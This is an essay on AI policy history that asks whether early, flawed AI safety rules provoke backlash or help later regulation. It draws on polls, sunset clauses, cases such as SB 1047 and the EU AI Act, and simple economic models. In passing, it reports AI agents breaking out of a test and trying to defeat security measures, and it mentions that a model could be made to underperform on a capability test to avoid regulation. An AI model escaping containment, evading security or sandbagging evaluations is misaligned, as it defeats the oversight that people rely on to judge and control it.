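A deadline can make up for a slow procedure. The EU amended the AI Act in under six months because the high-risk duties would otherwise have taken effect. Colorado's deadline had much less effect because the legislature could move it, and did so.

The longest-lasting damage came from statutory bars and from businesses that had adapted to a policy. A few lines in the 1974 act restricted seat-belt reminders long after most drivers had forgotten the interlock. Companies that had built strong encryption into their products became a lasting obstacle to government access. Public anger generally faded sooner, though European attitudes to genetically modified food lasted longer, perhaps partly because of the rules.

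None of the AI cases has produced a statutory bar so far. Federal preemption would come closest, because it would stop every state from using certain tools, including states that had never misused them.

Expertise often lasted longer than the rule that funded it. The American testing centre survived the end of Biden's order, and NIH still has its guidelines. Econofact's *Enacting Lasting Policies in an Era of Gridlock* (2021) gives a similar example from climate policy, where states that had built the capacity to regulate carbon emissions were more willing to adopt stronger policies later. Those states may have cared more about the climate to begin with, so the example is suggestive at best. The interlock is the exception, because NHTSA kept its staff but was too wary of drivers' reactions to use what the staff had learned.

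Replacements were narrower than the originals in Colorado, California and the EU's law on edited plants. But the EU's 2001 directive on GMOs was stricter than the 1990 one, and the federal AI bills of December 2026 would go much further than Biden's order. The difference may come from what legislators learned in between. When they have learned only how much compliance costs, the next law tends to be narrower. By 2001 European governments had also experienced a food scandal, and by late 2026 members of Congress had seen an AI agent break out of a test.

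The broad scope of the AI Act and the Colorado law gave their opponents more allies, as the research on American business regulation in the 1970s would predict. SB 1047 does not fit this pattern, because it covered only a handful of developers and still attracted fierce opposition from investors and start-ups, who thought it would eventually reach them or cut off the open models they relied on.

### Did early failures turn the public against regulation?

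The longest series of polls comes from YouGov, which asks Americans whether each of about 40 industries should be more or less regulated. YouGov's *Regulation of Industries* (2024) found that 49 per cent wanted AI "much more" regulated and 23 per cent "somewhat more". The total of 72 per cent was 15 points higher than in February 2023, while opinion on most other industries had hardly changed. YouGov's *Industry regulation* (2025) found a total of 71 per cent a year later.

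Between the polls of September 2024 and August 2025, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Trump revoked Biden's order, and Colorado's governor and legislators spent months arguing over how to fix their law. Support for regulation did not change noticeably. Only 512 people answered the 2025 poll's question about AI, so it could have missed a change of a few points, but it would have shown a large drop.

Other pollsters have repeated their own questions. Quinnipiac University (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and Navigator Research (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) asked about regulation, Pew Research Center (2026) about confidence in the government, and Napolitan News Service (2026) about AI itself.

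| Pollster | Question | Answer counted | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Should the AI industry be more or less regulated? | Much or somewhat more | 57 per cent in February 2023, 72 in September 2024, 71 in August 2025 |
| Quinnipiac University | Is the government doing enough to regulate the use of AI? | Not enough | 69 per cent in April 2025, 74 in March 2026 |
| Navigator Research | Do you want more or less regulation of AI? | More | 60 per cent in December 2025, 66 in October 2026 |
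| Pew Research Center | How confident are you that the government can regulate AI effectively? | Not too much or not at all | 62 per cent in 2024, 67 in February 2026 |
| Napolitan News Service | Are AI programs like ChatGPT good or bad for America? | Good | 35 per cent in June 2023, 48 in July 2025, 39 in March 2026 |

Voters had come to view AI more favorably by the summer of 2025, but the share of Americans who wanted it regulated did not change.

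Early failures are most likely to show up in answers to the Pew question, because it is about competence. Distrust rose slightly. But in 2024, under Biden, 70 per cent of Republicans lacked confidence in the government, compared with 54 per cent of Democrats. By February 2026, under Trump, Democrats were the more sceptical party, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*. People seem to have been judging whoever was in the White House rather than the record of any particular rule.

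Polls with different wording can suggest trends that aren't there. Governing (2023) reported a Pew finding that 67 per cent were concerned that regulation of generative AI would not go far enough. Bevan (2026), in *To AI or Not To AI?*, gives a Pew figure for 2024 of 58 per cent who said the government had "not gone far enough". The nine-point difference isn't reliable evidence of a fall in concern because, as reported, people in the first poll were predicting how far regulation would go, while those in the second were judging what the government had already done.

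Regulation is also easy to support when a poll question mentions no downside. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that a majority of voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead to China. A similar question in March 2025 had produced a similar result. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland concluded that Americans are wary of government regulation but warier of unregulated AI.

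Public support for AI regulation survived the early failures, but it mattered little because few people cared enough to vote on it. In December 2025, only 7 per cent of Americans put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, according to Navigator Research, a progressive polling project.

### Why AI safety policy revived in 2026

Any harm the early rules did was not enough to prevent a revival of federal safety policy in 2026. More capable models, that summer's incidents, warnings from inside the companies and the November elections could each explain the revival, and their timing helps distinguish between these explanations.

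More capable models best explain the beginning. Trump's order on early access was ready by 21 May and dealt with models that could carry out cyberattacks. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft in early June. Neither can have been a response to the Hugging Face hack, which became public in late July. But models had been improving quickly for years while Congress passed nothing, so this explanation works only if they had recently become good at something that worried officials. The order's focus on cyberattacks suggests that they had become good at carrying those out.

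The incidents are a more plausible explanation for what happened over the next few months. When Newsom revived the "kill switch" in September, he cited AI agents that had tried to defeat security measures. The share of voters who put AI among their top five issues also rose, from 11 per cent in August to 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October, according to Navigator Research. By then AI was level with crime and taxes, but still far behind inflation at 61 per cent.

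Leaders and employees of AI companies also issued public warnings in those months, and monthly polls cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of the incidents. Earlier history suggests that warnings alone achieve little, though they are easier to believe once something has visibly gone wrong. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress for regulation in 2023 and got none. Two years later he told Congress it was unnecessary, as Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) recounts.

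Brookings predicted in May 2025 that regulation would come back as the public learned of AI's harms. The forecast deserves some credit because it came before the revival. However, it focused on privacy, bias and false information, while the federal bills of 2026 mostly dealt with catastrophes.

The elections explain the terms of the later bills better than the demand for them. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September that Democrats had a significant advantage on AI. But in a poll by the AP-NORC research centre later that month, 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Few candidates can have won or lost on the issue. However, the Democrats' victory gave control of the next Congress to a party less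 interested in overriding state laws, and the main bills had dropped preemption by December.

All these causes probably contributed, with capability starting the process and the incidents speeding it up. The earlier rules had a smaller role, supplying definitions and thresholds that drafters could copy when they were suddenly in a hurry.

### How much eight cases can show

Eight cases are too few for statistics, and these eight are not independent. SB 1047 took its threshold from Biden's order, SB 53 borrowed from SB 1047, and New York amended its law to resemble SB 53. If one early choice in this chain was lucky, several cases look like successes because of it. The AI cases are also too recent to judge their long-term effects. Two years after the interlock, nobody could have known that the limits on reminders would last until 2012.

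No one can observe what would have happened without the first rule. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is gene editing in England and the EU, but even that is imperfect because the British government had its own reasons to hurry.

The choice of cases creates a bias too. People remember the interlock because it went wrong, and few people write histories of early rules that worked. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act is a useful check because Parliament passed it in 1990, the same year as the EU's first directive on releasing GMOs. It set up a regulator to license fertility clinics and embryo research, and banned keeping a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament updated the act in 2008 and let ministers permit one new technique, mitochondrial donation, by regulation, which they did in 2015 with Parliament's approval. The act fits the patterns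 above, since it had a specialist regulator and a practical way to change the rules. But the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, so the drafters had twelve years of experience, far more than anyone writing rules for chatbots had in 2023.

Econofact describes another quiet success, the American environmental laws of the 1980s that let companies trade permits to pollute. Later climate proposals could use the officials and systems these laws left in place. But Congress never adopted a national trading scheme for carbon, which shows that a successful first rule does not guarantee a second.

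With more cases like these, early rules would probably look less dangerous than they do in the table.

### Designing rules that last

Policy analysts usually ask whether a policy is cost-effective and fair, and sometimes whether it can pass. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, argue that analysts should also ask whether the policy will build or destroy its own support once it has passed. They offer a checklist of possible sources of political trouble, risk factors and warning signs, and apply it to the Affordable Care Act.

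Colorado's 2024 law shows how such a check might work for AI, because it met the conditions that Oberlander and Weaver associate with self-undermining policies. Lenders and software companies would have paid first, rejected job applicants had no association of their own, and the law's compulsory disclosures exposed it to a free-speech lawsuit. These problems were foreseeable before the vote. But SB 53 also protects unorganised people and compels disclosure, and it is still in force, so a checklist can identify a risk without showing how large it is.

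Patashnik has suggested several ways to prevent backlash, mostly with social programmes in mind. They include waiting until a programme is established before directing more of its benefits to poorer people, recognising when a reform threatens a group's identity or status, and relying more on taxes that people barely notice. Patashnik expects these strategies to improve a reform's chances but not to eliminate opposition.

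The advice about timing is the easiest to apply to AI. A legislature can begin with light duties and add heavier ones once a regulator is in place, which is roughly what California has done since SB 53. The advice about visibility is harder to apply. Hiding a law's costs may reduce opposition, but it also makes the law harder for voters to judge, and hidden benefits win no support. Econofact points out that few Americans noticed the tax cut in President Obama's 2009 stimulus, and his party lost the House the next year. The benefits of safety rules are already hard to see, so a regulator has good reason to publicise the dangerous flaws its tests find.

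Opponents of a reform who lose in one place often try another. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik says that reformers need to give people a reason to see the reform through, and to stop its opponents from regrouping as decisions move elsewhere. AI companies and their allies have gone from state legislatures to Congress, the courts and the White House, and no single statute could close all of those routes.

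Econofact gives more weight to institutions and organised allies. Before Medicare, the United States had no major organisation for older people. AARP then gained millions of members by selling insurance to supplement the new benefits, and became one of the country's most powerful lobbies. Independent auditors could lobby for AI safety rules in a similar way. If the law required large developers to hire them, as Illinois law now does, they would lose business whenever a legislature weakened that requirement. They would also have a reason to defend useless audits, much as companies that sell GM-free food have defended labels.

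Much of this advice rests on programmes that began when politics was calmer. Patashnik notes in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* that scholars developed the theory of policy feedback when the parties were less polarised and new programmes became established more easily, so a design that would have protected a law in 1965 may not be enough now.

### Sunset clauses and planned reviews

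A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Such clauses have a mixed record as a safeguard against bad early rules. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, under which state agencies would close unless the legislature reviewed and renewed them. About 36 states had similar laws by the early 1980s, and roughly a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs within ten years. The reviews took a lot of legislators' time and rarely closed an important agency.

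Whether a temporary measure outlasts its expiry date depends heavily on who is organised by then. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. The agencies that used them argued for keeping them, and Congress made 14 permanent in 2006. A 2002 programme under which the government shares insurers' losses from terrorism was due to end after three years, but Congress had renewed it four times by 2019. But Congress let its 1994 ban on assault weapons expire after ten years, although polls showed most Americans wanted to keep it.

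AI safety rules resemble the weapons ban more than the insurance programme. They have broad but shallow public support, and the companies that want them to lapse are well organised. A sunset clause may still be worth accepting if it wins the votes to pass a law, but it is a poor way to correct mistakes because it puts the good parts of the law at risk along with the bad.

A planned review is safer because the rule stays in force, but agencies can neglect the review. The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires American agencies to review, within ten years, every rule that significantly affects a large number of small businesses. Congress's auditors found in the 1990s that agencies interpreted this duty differently and that many had reviewed few of their rules. Agencies had little to lose by skipping a review, since the old rule continued without one.

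Even a review that takes place on time may change nothing for years. The GDPR requires the European Commission to report on the law every four years. Its first report, in 2020, recognised that regulators needed to handle cross-border cases more efficiently. The Commission proposed a faster procedure in 2023, which will apply from 2027.

Reviews work better when the reviewer can change the rule, as NIH could once it had a procedure for doing so. A legislature that does not want to give up that much power can keep a veto, as Congress did with airbags in 1974. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not use such vetoes without involving the president. Since 1996 Congress has instead had a fast procedure for cancelling new federal rules by a resolution that the president can sign or veto.

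## Whether to accept an imperfect early rule or wait

Legislators usually have to choose between a flawed safety rule now and the hope of a better one later. Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously have argued for waiting. Others reply that the better rule may never come, or may come after the harm it was meant to prevent.

### The case for waiting

Leicht's December 2024 article makes the most developed argument for waiting. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made politicians willing to consider AI rules, and safety groups took the opportunity. But the systems they feared most did not exist yet, so they had to justify restrictions with forecasts.

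Leicht thinks this damaged their credibility. The groups worded their warnings carefully, but politicians remembered the worst scenarios, and some came to believe that AI would very soon help people make dangerous pathogens. When studies then suggested that the models of the time added little to that risk, the groups that had stressed it lost some standing. Newsom's order of September 2026 cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, so the warning may have been early rather than wrong, though that would have made little difference to a politician who had already stopped listening.

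Early rules also create new paperwork immediately, but a rule against future dangers doesn't noticeably improve anyone's life for years. Meanwhile, opponents prepare for the next fight, as Leicht warned after the veto of SB 1047.

Leicht would have put the effort into government institutes that test AI models. These attracted little resistance, built expertise, and could later recommend rules with some authority. The American institute's testing outlived Biden's order, which supports this advice. But the institute tests only what developers agree to show it, so its work can prepare the way for a rule but cannot replace one.

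The argument depends on AI becoming dangerous gradually, with smaller accidents along the way, and Leicht concedes that it is less persuasive if AI's abilities jump. Anyone who thought 2022 offered the only chance should have asked for more. Events so far have mostly supported the case for patience. The Hugging Face hack alarmed legislators without any known injuries, and stricter bills followed. But one such warning is weak evidence that the next danger will also come with a warning.

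In *A Moving Target* (July 2025), Leicht added that nobody yet knew what a comprehensive law should regulate. After the EU added rules for general-purpose models to its AI Act, developers began improving those models by giving them more computing time to work on each answer, which a threshold based on training compute does not measure.

Leicht still opposed a moratorium on state laws and supported transparency rules, which are useful whatever form AI takes. Lawmakers could go further by passing a law that applies only once models reach a set level of ability. Leicht doubts this would work, because a developer could make its model do badly on the test to avoid being covered. Politicians would also get little credit for a law that did nothing at first.

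Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came to a similar view through experience. Clark worked at OpenAI in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) recalls that these misuses did occur, but mostly years later, with much better models, and so far with less serious effects than OpenAI had expected. Clark suspects that withholding the model even encouraged other people to build copies. Withholding it could not have worked for long anyway, since Clark roughly estimates that the cost of training such a model fell from about $50,000 to $250 in five years.

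Clark concluded that in AI policy "a little goes a long way", and that it is better to support a few measures that would help in any future than to bet on one forecast. Clark also warned that governments rarely give up a power once they have it. Europe's rules on genetically modified plants fit this warning, but NIH's restrictions on recombinant DNA and the reporting duty Biden imposed do not.

By March 2025 Clark was less comfortable with small steps. In *Import AI 405*, Clark (2025) thought powerful AI might arrive in late 2026 or 2027. If so, measures such as outside testing and better monitoring of the economy would "almost certainly not" be enough. Governments might then need to require testing before release, which Clark expected to be costly and to provoke the same kind of resistance as SB 1047.

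### Doubts about government itself

The argument in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) would count against a later rule as much as an early one. Tabarrok argues that governments care most about the next election, their military rivals and well-organised groups at home, whereas most victims of a global catastrophe would live in other countries or in the future. Tabarrok therefore expects governments to restrict useful civilian AI while racing to build military AI, much as they did with nuclear technology.

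Campaigners who win a law can lose control of it. American environmentalists won the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the effects of a project before approving it. According to Tabarrok, the law now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, so it obstructs the move to clean energy. Fear of AI can be redirected in the same way. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

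On the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter tlevin objected that the essay shows only that governments often regulate badly. To show that campaigning for a particular AI rule does harm, tlevin argued, Tabarrok would need to explain why the environmental act is a better guide than successes such as the Clean Air Act or the bans on leaded petrol. Another commenter, David Mathers, pointed out that a government can restrict private developers while spending heavily on military AI, so the fear of military AI is no reason to leave companies unrestricted.

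Readers of the forum LessWrong, where Tabarrok also posted the essay, disagreed about how much risk to accept. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, agreed that regulation often fails and had thought it most likely that industry would capture the regulators, but argued that "we have to try" because leaving advanced AI unregulated would be more dangerous. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, distrusted this reasoning because, if the people who think disaster is nearly certain are wrong, the drastic measures they favour could cause one, for example by putting AI in the hands of a totalitarian government.

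Ngo's objection applies most strongly to measures that concentrate power over AI, and much less to a duty to publish information, such as Kokotajlo's minimum proposal. Whether to act or wait therefore depends partly on what the early rule would let the government do.

### The case for acting early

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to change when it is new, but nobody then knows its effects well enough to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the 1900s that thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

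The Collingridge dilemma is a reason to act early, but also to expect early rules to be wrong. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Waiting too long can make a technology much harder to limit, as happened with strong encryption once ordinary products contained it.

In 2011, the legal scholar Gary Marchant described a "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than regulators can respond. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) applies the idea to AI. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* noted that the AI Act took over three years to pass and predicted that it would be hard to amend. The 2026 amendment passed quickly, but companies had little reason to resist it because it mainly postponed duties.

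AI has also been improving faster than when many of these arguments appeared. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Clark reports that in March 2025 the best model managed tasks of about an hour, and that this length was doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. That month, METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, and that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, it would double ten times in the three years a legislature took to pass a law.

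Delay also gives the industry time to gain political power. *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) describes this as a race. Policymakers can learn about many of a technology's harms only by watching people use it, and wide use requires a large industry. As the industry grows, it gains employees who vote, money for campaigns, and a presence in more electoral districts. By the time policymakers know which rule would be best, they may no longer be able to pass it. Leading firms may also lobby for standards that favour their own technology over a rival's.

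Callander's example is the cryptocurrency industry, the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. The AI industry's super PACs have not yet similarly stopped state legislatures from passing regulation. Callander's main remedy is to give an independent agency authority over AI before the industry becomes too strong. Callander would prefer a new agency, which the industry would find harder to capture. This remedy is close to Leicht's advice to build institutions first, although Callander worries about waiting and Leicht about haste.

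Election campaigns can also close political opportunities. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, published in January 2026, Leicht expected the best chance of a federal law to come soon after the new Congress met in January 2027. That chance would last until the presidential primary campaigns began around the end of the year, because candidates who want to campaign on an issue have a reason to leave it unsettled. Leicht did not expect good bills to pass by default during this period, and advised finding the best version of whatever politicians already wanted to do, such as by making a child safety law address chatbots' tendency to deceive and flatter their users.

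Advocates who wait for a better bill may find that every bill has flaws someone considers fatal. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI criticizes some writers for accepting the need for targeted rules on catastrophic risk but opposing both SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act when those bills were under consideration. Waiting also doesn't stop others from proposing rules. American state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. If careful drafters hold back, someone else may write the first rule, and it could cause the backlash they were trying to avoid.

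### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

An early rule can also fail at its own purpose. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how a minimum safety standard can leave a product less safe than no standard.

The model has a developer, which builds a general-purpose AI system, and an adapter, which turns it into a product such as a medical chatbot. The developer first pays for some level of safety, and the adapter can then add more. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product because customers value safety. Each extra unit of safety costs a firm more than the last, so dividing the work between the two firms is cheapest.

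In the simplest version, the revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose they split the revenue equally. Without regulation:

- The developer raises safety to 0.25.
- The adapter adds another 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5.
- Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires the adapter, but not the developer, to make sure that the finished product reaches at least 0.49. This looks harmless, because the product was already safer than that. But the developer now knows that the adapter must reach 0.49 whatever happens. It can stop spending on safety altogether:

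- The developer adds nothing and still receives half the revenue, a profit of 0.245.
- The adapter has to supply all 0.49 by itself. It barely breaks even, with a profit of about 0.005, but that is better than leaving the market.
- The product ends up at 0.49 instead of 0.5.

The loss of safety is tiny in this example, but it can be larger. With the same numbers, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the developer stop spending, and the product then only just meets the standard. A standard of 0.38 would cut safety by almost a quarter. A standard above 0.5 cannot reduce safety, because it requires more than the firms would have provided anyway.

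In the same model, the regulator can avoid this problem by requiring at least 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product. Safety then doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Both firms would like to invest more if they could trust each other, but without a rule the adapter would save money by doing less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

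Real regulators cannot measure safety on a single scale. Customers also may not pay more for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. If safety brings no revenue, the developer has little reason to invest in it even without a rule, so there is less voluntary investment for a weak rule to reduce. The model is therefore better evidence about faulty products than about catastrophic risk.

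The model still gives a reason to look at who has to comply with an early rule. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed a version of the AI Act that would have kept binding duties for high-risk uses but set only codes of conduct for general-purpose AI models. That is close to the arrangement that backfires in the model. SB 1047 and SB 53, by contrast, put their duties on developers.

### Complacency after a first success

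A successful early rule can also make a later one less likely if politicians decide they have dealt with the problem. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of this in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which players represent the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies competing to develop extremely powerful AI. In some games, governments took strong action on safety early and then turned to other goals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that real governments might do the same and return to safety only after a serious accident.

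The finding is only suggestive. It comes from the recollections of three people who ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024, only 17 of which have written records. The three organisers say the pattern appeared "sometimes" but do not count how often. The games also gave little support to waiting. Government players usually reacted too late, and no team that was ready to release the most powerful kind of AI delayed it because of safety concerns, although the organisers almost always offered the choice.

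Research on whether small steps lead to larger ones is no more conclusive. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found examples for and against the idea that a weak rule makes politicians more willing to accept a strong one. The most rigorous study it found was a 1983 analysis of the "foot-in-the-door" effect, the idea that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a large one, and the results were mixed. The post still favours weak rules, partly because supporting one often has little downside. Endorsing SB 53, for instance, did not take support away from a stronger bill, because none was competing with it.

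### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. Let b be the early rule's own benefit minus its costs, and V the value of a good later policy. Let p0 be the chance of getting that later policy without the early rule, and p1 the chance with it. Accepting the early rule is worthwhile if

b + (p1 − p0)V > 0.

Suppose that b is 2 and V is 100, so the later policy matters fifty times as much as the early rule. Suppose also that the early rule causes either a backlash, which lowers the chance of the later policy by 10 percentage points, or learning, which raises it by 5. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

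A backlash then subtracts 10 units and learning adds 5. If q is the probability of a backlash, the expected total is 2 − 10q + 5(1 − q), or 7 − 15q. Accepting the rule therefore has a positive expected value if q is below 7/15, or about 47 per cent. If the early rule had no value of its own, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

This assumes that the later policy will come in time to be useful. Let s be the chance that it does, because no irreversible harm happens first. The later policy's value then has to be multiplied by s, and the condition becomes

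b + s(p1 − p0)V > 0.

The table shows how likely a backlash can be before waiting is better. The last column is for a rule whose own costs slightly exceed its benefits.

| Chance that the later policy comes in time (s) | Useful early rule (b = 2) | Slightly harmful early rule (b = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | Accept if backlash is below 47 per cent | Accept if below 27 per cent |
| 50 per cent | Accept if below 60 per cent | Accept if below 20 per cent |
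| 20 per cent | Accept unless backlash is certain | Never accept |

If the harm may come before a later law can pass, protecting that law's chances matters less. This strengthens the case for a useful early rule but weakens the case for a harmful one, because the main reason to accept a harmful rule was that legislators might learn from it for next time. People who expect powerful AI within a year or two should care more about whether the first rule works and less about how it affects later politics. Urgency is a good reason to require testing that finds real dangers, but not to require paperwork that doesn't find them.

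An early rule may also make the later policy more likely to come in time, for example by catching a dangerous model before its release. Even a small amount of such protection can outweigh a considerable political risk. Suppose the later policy has a 40 per cent chance of being adopted without the early rule, and the early rule raises s, the chance that the policy comes in time, from 50 to 55 per cent. Accepting the useful rule is then worthwhile unless a backlash is more than about 82 per cent likely. If s stayed at 50 per cent, the threshold would be 60 per cent.

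The least reliable part of the calculation is the estimate of p0, the chance of a good policy after waiting. Leicht's argument implies that this chance rises as the dangers become clearer, while Callander's implies that it falls as the industry grows stronger. Either way, the comparison should use the chance at the time of the second attempt, which may be very different from today's.
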